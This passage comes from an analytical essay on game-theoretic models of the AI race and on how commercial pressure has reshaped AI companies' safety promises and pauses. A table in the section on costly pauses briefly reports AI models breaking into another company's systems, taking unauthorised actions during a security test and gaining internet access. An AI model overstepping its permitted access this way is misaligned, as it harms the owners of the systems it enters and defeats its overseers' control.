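Trust can't restore pacing, because the two firms no longer have a collective action problem. Both prefer racing, even though a race that never stops is certain to end in disaster, after about 56 years on average in this example. They prefer it because the only loss they count is their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the harm to society. Racing at a = 4 is therefore another gamble that is profitable for the firms but may be terrible for everyone else.

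The source of the profit matters as well as its size, and restraint is hardest when every firm in the industry profits from going faster. If a is 4 but b is 3, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 2, and pacing is possible again. Most of what each firm gains by advancing then comes at its rival's expense, so the two gain little by racing together.

For a given prize, a greater danger helps. With a at 2, racing is the firms' only option when λ is below 0.5. They may either race or pace when λ is between 0.5 and 1, and will not race forever when it is above 1. Faster safety research can have the same effect. With a at 4 and λ still at 0.9, pacing becomes possible once safety advances at 70% of the maximum speed of development, and racing stops being an equilibrium at just under 78%. But the result that racing stops being an equilibrium depends on the hazard being constant. If the risk rises in proportion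 to the firms' distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research almost keeps up with full-speed development.

Whether firms race also depends on how far behind safety already is. Two equal firms above the threshold would have to stop and let safety catch up, and the risk would continue while they waited. With a at 2 and λ at 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that they will wait at most about three and a half years. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, they race even under the strategy that would otherwise have them pace.

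These figures illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts. The model requires r to be larger than a − b, so profits can't keep growing faster than the firms discount them, and it leaves out the explosive growth that some developers expect. It also assumes that both firms know the hazard.

### Models that rivals cannot see

AI companies use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, so a company that had promised to pace could race in secret for a while. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between building a model and releasing it. Profits, risk and rivals' knowledge all depend on released models. A firm that breaks its promise gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead permanently even after the rival starts racing too.

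Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is, and above the upper one it can survive any lag. Between the cutoffs, the longest lag it can survive depends heavily on how dangerous racing is. With a = 2 and the other values as before, pacing can survive a lag of about 17 years if the annual hazard is 1.8%, but only 14 months if it is 1.1% (or six weeks, if everything in the model happened ten times as fast). So secrecy does the most harm when the danger is barely great enough to make pacing worthwhile. Firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an outside evaluator.

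This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams are safest when they know nothing. But those teams can't respond to one another, so they can only use information to judge how close the race is. When firms can change speed, they can also use it to reward each other's restraint and punish each other's cheating.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. In its model, the risk comes only from advancing, so it ends when both firms have stopped. Suppose a firm's own progress adds 10% a year to its profits, its rival's progress takes away 4%, and the annual risk starts at zero and rises by one percentage point each year. The firms would do best to stop together after six years, when the annual risk reaches the 6% they gain by advancing together. The cumulative chance of disaster by then would be 16%.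 But each firm gains 10% by carrying on, so neither stops until the annual risk reaches 10%, after ten years, and the cumulative chance of disaster rises to 39%.

Between the sixth and tenth years, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. After the tenth year, they are in an assurance game, in which each wants to stop if the other does. They stop if each can see immediately that the other has stopped and knows that the other is rational. So the danger restrains them only after they have taken most of the risk.

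If news of a rival's decision travels too slowly, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, and such a race is certain to end in disaster. Doubts about the rival can have the same effect. Fudenberg and Koh examine a case in which both firms would like to stop immediately, but each thinks the other might be the kind that never stops. When the firms have little trust that the other is willing to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race to disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

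Better monitoring can also backfire. If a firm will soon learn whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first. When trust is moderate, a modest improvement in monitoring can therefore break an equilibrium in which both firms would have stopped at once, and only a much larger improvement restores it.

### A danger that appears on both sides

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two players are close to deploying AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost I. The AGI is safe with probability π and is then worth V, of which the other player receives a share S. If it is not safe, each player suffers a loss of D. The two expected payoffs are

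Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both. It cancels when a player compares leading with following, so leading is better whenever V exceeds

I/((1 − 2S)π)

however large D is. For deployment to be worth anything in itself, though, V has to exceed

(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

which rises with D. Between these two values lies what Tan calls the "suicide region", where players deploy although they expect to lose by it. A greater danger makes the region wider.

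For example, suppose I is 1, π is 90%, D is 100 and S is zero, so that the winner takes everything. Leading is better than following if V is above 1.1, but deploying has a positive expected payoff only if V is above 12.2. At V = 10, the leader's expected payoff is −2 and the follower's is −10, so a player who is sure that the other is about to deploy should deploy first. If D is 200, the upper limit of the suicide region rises from 12.2 to 23.3.

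Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that holds back its missiles can expect to survive as long as the other side is deterred too, so a greater loss makes a first strike less attractive. Tan also expects a "warning shot", such as an AI accident that kills many people but not everyone, to do little to slow the race, because it would raise players' estimates of D, which has already cancelled out. That seems too pessimistic, because an accident might also convince each player that the other had become more cautious.

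Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, find that a great enough danger can make restraint stable. Two countries each choose a careful or an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If only one of them accelerates, the careful one still has a chance x of finishing first, where x is less than a half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c. Accelerating against a careful rival pays if

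(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Let A be 100, B 20 and x 25%. The table gives a country's expected payoff.

| | Rival is careful | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 60 | 40 − c |
| Accelerate | 80 − c | 60 − c |

When c is below 20, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When c is above 20, each prefers to be careful if the other is, so they are in an assurance game. If B were 80 instead of 20, a c of just over 5 would be enough to create an assurance game.

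*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, shows the same change from one game to the other in an even simpler model, where two sides decide whether to build superintelligence at all. Mutual restraint becomes stable once the chance of doom exceeds the break-even probability, which is B/(B + L) in the notation used earlier for a single gamble. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise argue that states face a trust problem rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because the assumptions that would make superintelligence worth racing for also imply that the race is extremely dangerous.

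### Why the models disagree

Tan's cancellation also occurs in the RAND table. If the rival accelerates, a country compares 40 − c with 60 − c, so c does not affect its choice. The models therefore imply the same response to a rival who is going to race. But Abraham and colleagues also consider a rival who holds back. In that case the danger does not cancel, because the country can still avoid it.

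Tan's comparison of leading and following leaves out that possibility. To add it, suppose that both players get 0 if neither deploys, and that each has an even chance of being first if both try to deploy. With V at 10 and D at 100, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −10 |
| Deploy | −2 | −6 |

This remains an assurance game for every D above 80. In the suicide region, restraint is therefore stable if the players trust each other, and they need less trust when the danger is greater. With D at 100, a player should wait if it thinks the rival is at least 67% likely to wait. With D at 200, the required likelihood falls to 25%.

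Tan attributes the disagreement to timing. Abraham and colleagues describe countries that have not yet started racing, while in Tan's model the race is under way and each player assumes the other will accelerate. But timing alone can't explain the disagreement, because the firms in both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers are already developing AI and can still slow down or stop. The danger cancels out of a player's decision only if a rival is about to do something irreversible and will do it whatever anyone else decides.

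The models also differ on whether waiting makes AI safer. In Tan's model, the chance that AGI is safe rises with the time spent on safety research, but a player who waits gets that benefit only if the rival waits too. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing paper, safety advances at a speed that neither firm controls, and a leader that slows down reduces the risk for both until its rival catches up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states can learn how to reduce a technology's risks before they deploy it. The lagging state does not use the technology until it has caught up if the two sides are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable.

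The second mover's payoff, S, matters just as much. Tan expects it to be close to zero, because the first AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. If the second mover received half the value, nobody would have a reason to deploy first, so Tan recommends sharing the value. Sharing would also help in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where the enmity between teams, e, falls as losing becomes more bearable.

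Income earned along the way can undo restraint even if the final danger is great. Abraham and colleagues show this in a second version of their model, where AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn something from their programmes until then. Let p be the chance that it doesn't arrive in a given round, and let G be the extra income per round from accelerating against a careful rival. If each country sticks to one programme throughout, careful development is stable only if

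G < (c − (0.5 − x)(A − B))(1 − p)/p

With c at 30 and p at 50%, extra income of up to 10 a round does not make a country accelerate. With p at 90%, anything above 1.1 does. So when AGI is a long way off, quite modest profits from today's systems can outweigh the catastrophe, even though c is well above the 20 that was enough to deter acceleration in the one-off game. The threat of retaliation helps, because a country that accelerates alone will soon face a rival that does the same. But if both earn a lot more by accelerating together than by going carefully, they have little reason to fear that outcome.

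### Which assumptions fit the present race

Today's race between companies looks most like the one in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. Companies can change how fast they develop AI, they earn money from each generation of models, and a company that comes second still has customers. Their leaders also describe a choice roughly like the one in the paper's model. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Hassabis said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

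If they meant it, they think that the danger is above the lower cutoff and that the obstacle is a lack of trust. But a company that intended to race might say the same, since it would lose nothing by sounding willing. The statements would be better evidence if a company had accepted a binding limit that took effect once its rivals accepted it too. Nobody has measured the hazard or the speed of safety research well enough to check the claim directly. The potential profits give some reason to doubt it, because the faster a company's profits would grow in a race, the greater the danger needed to make it slow down.

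Restraint is also probably harder than in Fudenberg and Koh's two-company model because more than two companies are building AI. A pause by the leader achieves less if several rivals are close behind, and a pledge is less reliable if several companies could be secretly breaking it.

The suicide region describes a later stage of the race that may never come. It applies only if a system is so powerful that whoever deploys it first leaves everyone else with almost nothing, and a rival is about to deploy one. People disagree about whether being first would be that decisive, and a company or government that acts today as though that stage had arrived gives its rivals a reason to race too. Still, Tan usefully warns that monitoring could keep both sides calm for years by showing that neither was close to AGI, then set off a rush to deploy when it showed that one of them was.

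Another part of Tan's model already fits the companies well. If a player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, it has an additional reason to go first, worth

D × (π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls this the "saviour premium", and cites Amodei, Altman and Musk as people who have justified competing in this way. The premium grows with the danger, so the people most worried about AI can have the strongest motive to race. In the previous example with D at 200, a player would wait if it thought its rival was at least 25% likely to wait. If it instead believes that its own AGI is 95% likely to be safe and its rival's only 85%, it would wait only if it thought its rival was at least 90% likely to wait. Both players can believe that their own AGI is more likely to be safe, but at least one of them must be wrong.

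Competition between states is closer to the RAND model, though that model assumes identical players, which the United States and China are not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states consider losing control of AI bad enough, both pause. If they consider it somewhat less bad, they may both pause or both race, depending on trust. The leader may also pause while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. When the two are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race. Roussel and colleagues think that concern about AI is growing, but concede that the room for a moratorium on superintelligence currently looks limited. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) concludes with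 similar caution that adding cumulative existential risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation.

Most of these models assume that everyone agrees on how great the danger is. This is their least realistic assumption, since even experts disagree enormously. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, so restraint requires a perceived risk of at least 10%. If one side puts the risk at 20% and the other at 1%, the second will build regardless of what the first does. The first knows this, so the danger cancels when it compares building with holding back, as Tan describes, and it may well build too. A greater danger therefore restrains the race only if even the least worried rival capable of building AI believes in it.

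## What commercial pressure has done to safety at AI companies

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a larger prize is enough to stop two companies from slowing down. We can check that prediction against real AI companies, which since 2023 have published safety promises and then revised them while their income grew. Anthropic has one of the longest records. It is also a demanding test of the claim that profit erodes safety, because its founders set it up partly to reduce the risks of AI. If commercial pressure changed Anthropic's behaviour, it would probably have a greater effect on companies that care less about safety.

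### A promise to pause, and its exceptions

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards that each level of AI capability would require. If a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause until they were. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, counts eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. It also notes that Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest rewrite, describes the commitment to pause as "implied", while others think it was stronger.

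Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy always had an exception, which was narrow at first. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help to prevent it. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, though it would also press the US government to regulate. Now a rival that was merely careless and nearly as advanced could trigger the exception, which could happen in ordinary competition.

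Anthropic loosened some details too. In October 2024, after finishing its latest round of testing three days late, it extended the maximum gap between full rounds from three months to six. It said the shorter gap had led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to have the tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one.

Anthropic's change of May 2025 looks more awkward. The company was preparing a set of protections called ASL-3, which includes filters to block questions about weapons and stronger defences for a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. On 14 May it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who try to steal the weights. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal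 a model, and that the danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting past the filters. That may be correct. But a company in a hurry to release a model would also want to believe it, and outsiders can't tell how much the hurry influenced the decision.

### The 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) blames a "collective action problem", arguing that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If one pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

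The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans still include ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now one of the recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. In return, it promised a public Risk Report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments.

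Anthropic's models had been getting close to one of the thresholds that the company removed. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had made the risks of misaligned AI acceptable. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but conceded that it was becoming harder to be confident. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of AI progress into one.

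The timing suggests that the old rule was about to become a burden. However, Anthropic voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same ground. It was also unusually frank about its reason for the rewrite. It said the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic was describing its own exposure to the motivated reasoning that Ethyl's scientists showed. Dropping those requirements removes the incentive, but also the protection they provided.

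Later versions changed less. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In July it specified that the threshold for automated research concerns the overall pace of AI progress, so the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made research dramatically faster but something else kept the overall pace from rising. The table shows the commitments about rivals in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. "Highly capable" means past the automated research threshold.

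| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no rival is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |
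| A rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table does not cover a close race against a careless rival, even though that situation prompted the rewrite. In such a race, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

The second promise suits an assurance game, but it requires a lot of assurance. If four rivals had such models and each independently had an 80% chance of showing that it had contained the risk, there would be only a 41% chance that all four would do so. And if every company adopted the same rule, each could be left waiting for evidence from the others.

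### GovAI's criticism and partial defence

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first because they thought dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and keeping it would have shown everyone the company took the danger seriously. Reporting a high risk and then justifying the release has neither effect. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports.

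Some of Williams and Freund's criticisms concern steps Anthropic could have taken regardless of what its rivals did. It could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of very capable models. It still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and independent review is compulsory only in narrow circumstances. They add that if Anthropic really thinks the obstacle is collective action, it should press harder for regulation.

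On reflection they became more favourable. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the exception had made the promise conditional anyway. They thought the company could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it but use the exception, or drop it openly. Using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Dropping the promise openly seemed best. They also stress that Anthropic lowered none of the safeguards already in place.

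Changing a promise does not by itself lower a safeguard, but the same safeguard protects less as models become more dangerous. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon. If each attempt that gets through becomes ten times as likely to end in an attack, the expected harm is ten times as high, even though nobody has weakened the filter. The old policy would have required stronger protection as capabilities grew, and the rewrite put that in doubt.

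The choice between pausing and keeping up was also less stark than it seemed in February. A company might well lose its position if it paused for a long time, but a pause can be short. Anthropic stopped some of its training for several weeks that summer, and in November it still completed the largest initial public offering on record.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI's safety rules, like Anthropic's, take into account that competitors may be less careful. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the equivalent of Anthropic's policy, under which it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It has promised to first confirm that the risks have really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,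 and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind had gone further two months earlier, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one company used them. It also warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. Anthropic's rewrite a year later brought it closer to a position that one of its main rivals already held.

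Some of these clauses would be easier for a company to abuse than others. OpenAI's clause depends on a release, which is public, so outsiders can check whether the company had grounds to invoke it. Anthropic's 2024 exception also covered rivals that were only on track to pass a threshold, and a worried company can nearly always believe that some rival is. OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the careless rival, but the weaker that rival's safeguards are, the less this promise requires.

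All three companies can defend their rules with a reasonable version of the replacement excuse, since withholding a dangerous capability protects few people if another company already sells it. The clauses show that companies expect competitive pressure on their safeguards, but they aren't evidence that any company has yielded to it.

### What the companies earn and owe

The money at stake has grown fast. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose about thirteenfold to $33.2 billion, of which $17 billion came in the third quarter (AP, 2026, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*). It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but $94 billion of that was an accounting charge linked to financing agreements. The operating result, which gives a better idea of the business, went from a profit of $974 million in the second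 quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, when Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Revenue growth also slowed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Anthropic's spending commitments may push it towards speed more than its income does. By early November it had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within a year. In September, Dina (2026) put the commitments at $518 billion in *'We must pay Google the difference'* and reported that the company largely could not cancel them.

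At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year, slightly less than the next year's computing bill, and it also has to pay its employees. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the public offering raised $81 billion. That would cover the first year's bill but only about 9% of the total. To pay the rest, the company has to keep growing or keep finding investors, and both probably depend on having models that customers prefer. This pressure would exist even if nobody at Anthropic cared about getting rich.

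During a pause in training, customers and safety researchers could use the computing power instead, so it would not go to waste. But a pause could delay the better models that are supposed to pay for the computing power. Six weeks' share of the $70 billion is about $8 billion.

Investors also expect growth. At the end of November they valued Anthropic at $1.42 trillion, about 21 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic must keep offering better models to justify such valuations, and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into expanding AI over five years. Mills concludes that moving fast is much more lucrative than slowing down.

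Anthropic's shareholders have less power to demand speed than most shareholders do. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests, and a trust whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake has authority over some board seats. Customers and creditors have accepted no such limits. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public benefit status might lead some investors to discount the shares. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the prospectus warned buyers that safety measures might slow the company's progress against competitors and affect its revenue.

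### What departing staff have said

Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on aligning advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, and that people familiar with the testing blamed competition. OpenAI said automation had made its tests more efficient. Of all this evidence, the shorter testing time comes closest to showing that competition weakened a safeguard, though outsiders cannot easily judge whether the faster tests were worse.

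Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, now runs the AI Futures Project. He told Mills that he does not believe companies can scale up AI safely and that employees who help them do it are doing something wrong. OpenAI staff still invite him to speak, and he says they constantly discuss among themselves whether they should stop and whether they are "the good guys". If he is right, many people at the companies have mixed feelings about their work.

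Anthropic has faced similar criticism. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also describes several well-known safety researchers who broke with the company in 2026, some because they thought it had pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

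Amodei answered the general charge in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 30 November. He writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, for its mission. He still opposes stopping AI, but says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety, which he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always take an interest in the practice after hearing this from a few recruits. This is plausible, since good AI researchers are scarce and many of them worry about safety, but the only evidence for the strength of the effect is Amodei's own account. He admits that a company influences others more when it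 is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field, so a company could use his argument to justify almost any amount of racing.

People who resign from AI companies usually give up a large income, so there is little reason to doubt their sincerity. They know how their employers divided up staff and time, but they are less reliable on why executives made a decision, because they often had to guess. Employees who stay may have shares to protect, but some are dissatisfied too. In the summer of 2026, Amodei and more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary.

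### Pauses that cost something

In 2026, two AI companies repeatedly stopped work on their most valuable products, which they would not have done if profit always came first. The table lists the cases described by Nolan and by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, and one that OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

| Company and time | What it held back | For how long | What prompted it |
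|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training | Two weeks | Its models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test |
| Anthropic, summer | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, including unauthorised actions by a model during a British government security test |
| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
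| Anthropic, November | Training of its next model | At least six weeks | No particular incident, according to Amodei |

The first three pauses followed embarrassing failures, so even a company that cared only about money might have paused. Few customers want a model that breaks into other people's computers, and both companies were preparing to sell shares. Nolan thought they were competing to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers would leave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, called the pauses a good first step but wanted companies to slow down in ways that outsiders could predict and verify.

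Anthropic's November delay is better evidence because it did not follow an accident. Amodei said the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and might wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The company was also moving more than 100 people, including senior leaders, from building models to safety and security. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it had also stopped the general release of new advanced models.

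Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it finishes training a model before using that model to develop the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models, so the company has so far imposed on itself roughly a fifth of the wait it wants for everyone. This is what one would expect from a company that wants more restraint but fears restraining itself alone, and also from one that wants credit for restraint while giving up little. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei describing six weeks as "very substantial", which is a fair description in an industry where a lead may last only months.

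Despite the delay, Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.86%, at $106.45, which added $190 billion to the company's value. *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (정, 2026) mentions the interpretation that investors were rewarding safety, but also gives reasons to doubt it. The shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before, so bargain hunters may have been buying. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which may have impressed investors with what its models could do.

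The shares were already volatile, having gained 10.98% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). The delay was also partly known already, because eleven days before the announcement the prospectus had disclosed that Anthropic had put off training a new model for more than a month to guard against theft. This was probably the same delay, or part of it.

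We could have learned little from the share price about how investors judged the delay. Suppose it pushed back all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks, and that investors discount profits at 10% a year. The company would lose about 1.2% of its value, or $14 billion, which is too small to detect in a share price that moves by 10% or more in a day. Investors may also have seen that six weeks matters little if customers stay. They might react very differently to a delay of a year, or to one that let a rival take the lead.

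Before releasing its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese AI company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the improvement. The sacrifice was modest, but it suggests that at least some companies will give up some capability for safety even in a race, and that at least some Chinese companies care about safety.

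### Telling the motives apart

None of these cases shows an AI company trying to earn more by removing a safeguard it thought necessary. The companies have put weaker promises in writing, and they name competition as the reason. Profit may have driven that competition, but this is an inference and hard to test, because a company would behave in nearly the same way whether it wanted money, feared that a careless rival would build dangerous AI first, or feared that an authoritarian state would.

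The motives also reinforce one another. A company that fears its rivals needs revenue to buy enough computing power to keep up, and a government that fears China has reason to help it earn that revenue. President Trump, who has said he will not slow AI down, wrote in September 2026 that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" An executive could say the same out of any or all of the three motives.

Still, the motives should lead to different choices in some situations. A company that fears only its domestic rivals should welcome a binding law that slows all of them equally. One that fears a foreign state should accept such a law only if something also holds that state back, such as export controls on chips or a treaty. A company that mainly wants profit may oppose the law in either case, because even a shared slowdown delays its income. Amodei asks for American legislation, talks with China and continued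 export controls, which fits fear of rivals and states better than a desire for profit alone. But general support for regulation commits a company to little, so it is much weaker evidence of motive than what Anthropic and the others tell legislators about the wording of a bill that would delay their next models.

A pause by one company alone would also help show what motivates its rivals. If they were mainly afraid of being overtaken, they could slow down a little while it was paused. If they mainly wanted its customers, they would speed up. The pauses of summer 2026 came close to such a test, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both just had accidents, so each had its own reason to stop.

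Fear of falling behind cannot explain haste in a company that is far ahead. Anthropic has promised to delay if it gains a clear lead with a highly capable model, so its conduct in that position would reveal a lot about its motives. But Anthropic itself decides whether it has such a lead. Outsiders can more easily watch safeguards that reduce sales but hardly slow research, such as refusing dangerous requests from paying customers. If a company weakened those safeguards while its research continued at full speed, the race with competitors would be a poor explanation for the change.

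Internal records would be the best evidence. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other companies' models are also dangerous, its current policy requires it to explain this in a Risk Report. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the trust must both approve. The reports could show how often Anthropic relies on its rivals' conduct, and the meeting minutes might show how often anyone mentioned revenue. Historians learned what Midgley and Hayhurst really thought about leaded petrol from private letters and memos, but only long after the fuel had done most of its harm.

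## Ways to stop profit from defeating mitigation

A company or state will not mitigate a shared danger if its profit from the danger, b, plus the cost of mitigation, c, exceeds dL, the share of the harm it adds that it bears itself. A government can charge the party for the harm it does to others, or reduce b by taking away part of the profit. The parties can also make binding commitments to mitigate before they know how large b will be, or change what each can expect from the others.

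### Making the danger more expensive

If every party had to pay for all the harm it caused, each would compare its gain with the total harm, NdL, instead of only its own share, dL. In the ten-party example with a private gain of 3, a party that abstained from mitigation would gain 4 but lose 2 itself and owe the others 18, so all ten would mitigate.

Liability can also stop a race. In Tan's model, the loss from a catastrophe drops out of the decision to deploy AGI because both players suffer it, but a liability that only the deployer pays does not. If F is that liability, Tan's payoffs imply that going first is no better than following once

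F ≥ ((1 − 2S)πV − I)/(1 − π)

If a safe AGI is worth 10 to its owner (V = 10), the AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, deployment costs 1, and whoever comes second gets nothing, then F has to be at least 80, or eight times V.

Few companies could pay that much, and as Shavell showed, a company has no reason to care about liability that exceeds its assets. After a catastrophe, there might be no court to order the payment and nobody to receive it. Liability is better suited to smaller disasters. Amodei (2026) feared in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company worth $1.42 trillion, as Anthropic was at the end of November, could pay for much of that damage if its shares kept enough of their value afterwards.

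In his second essay on pacing, Amodei says that companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed every AI law, but that liability alone can't ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, because the incentives are misaligned.

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay before an accident, and an insurer has good reason to inspect its customers and charge the careless ones more. But insurers can go bankrupt too. In 1957 the US Congress capped what nuclear operators could owe for an accident, partly because insurers would not cover the worst case.

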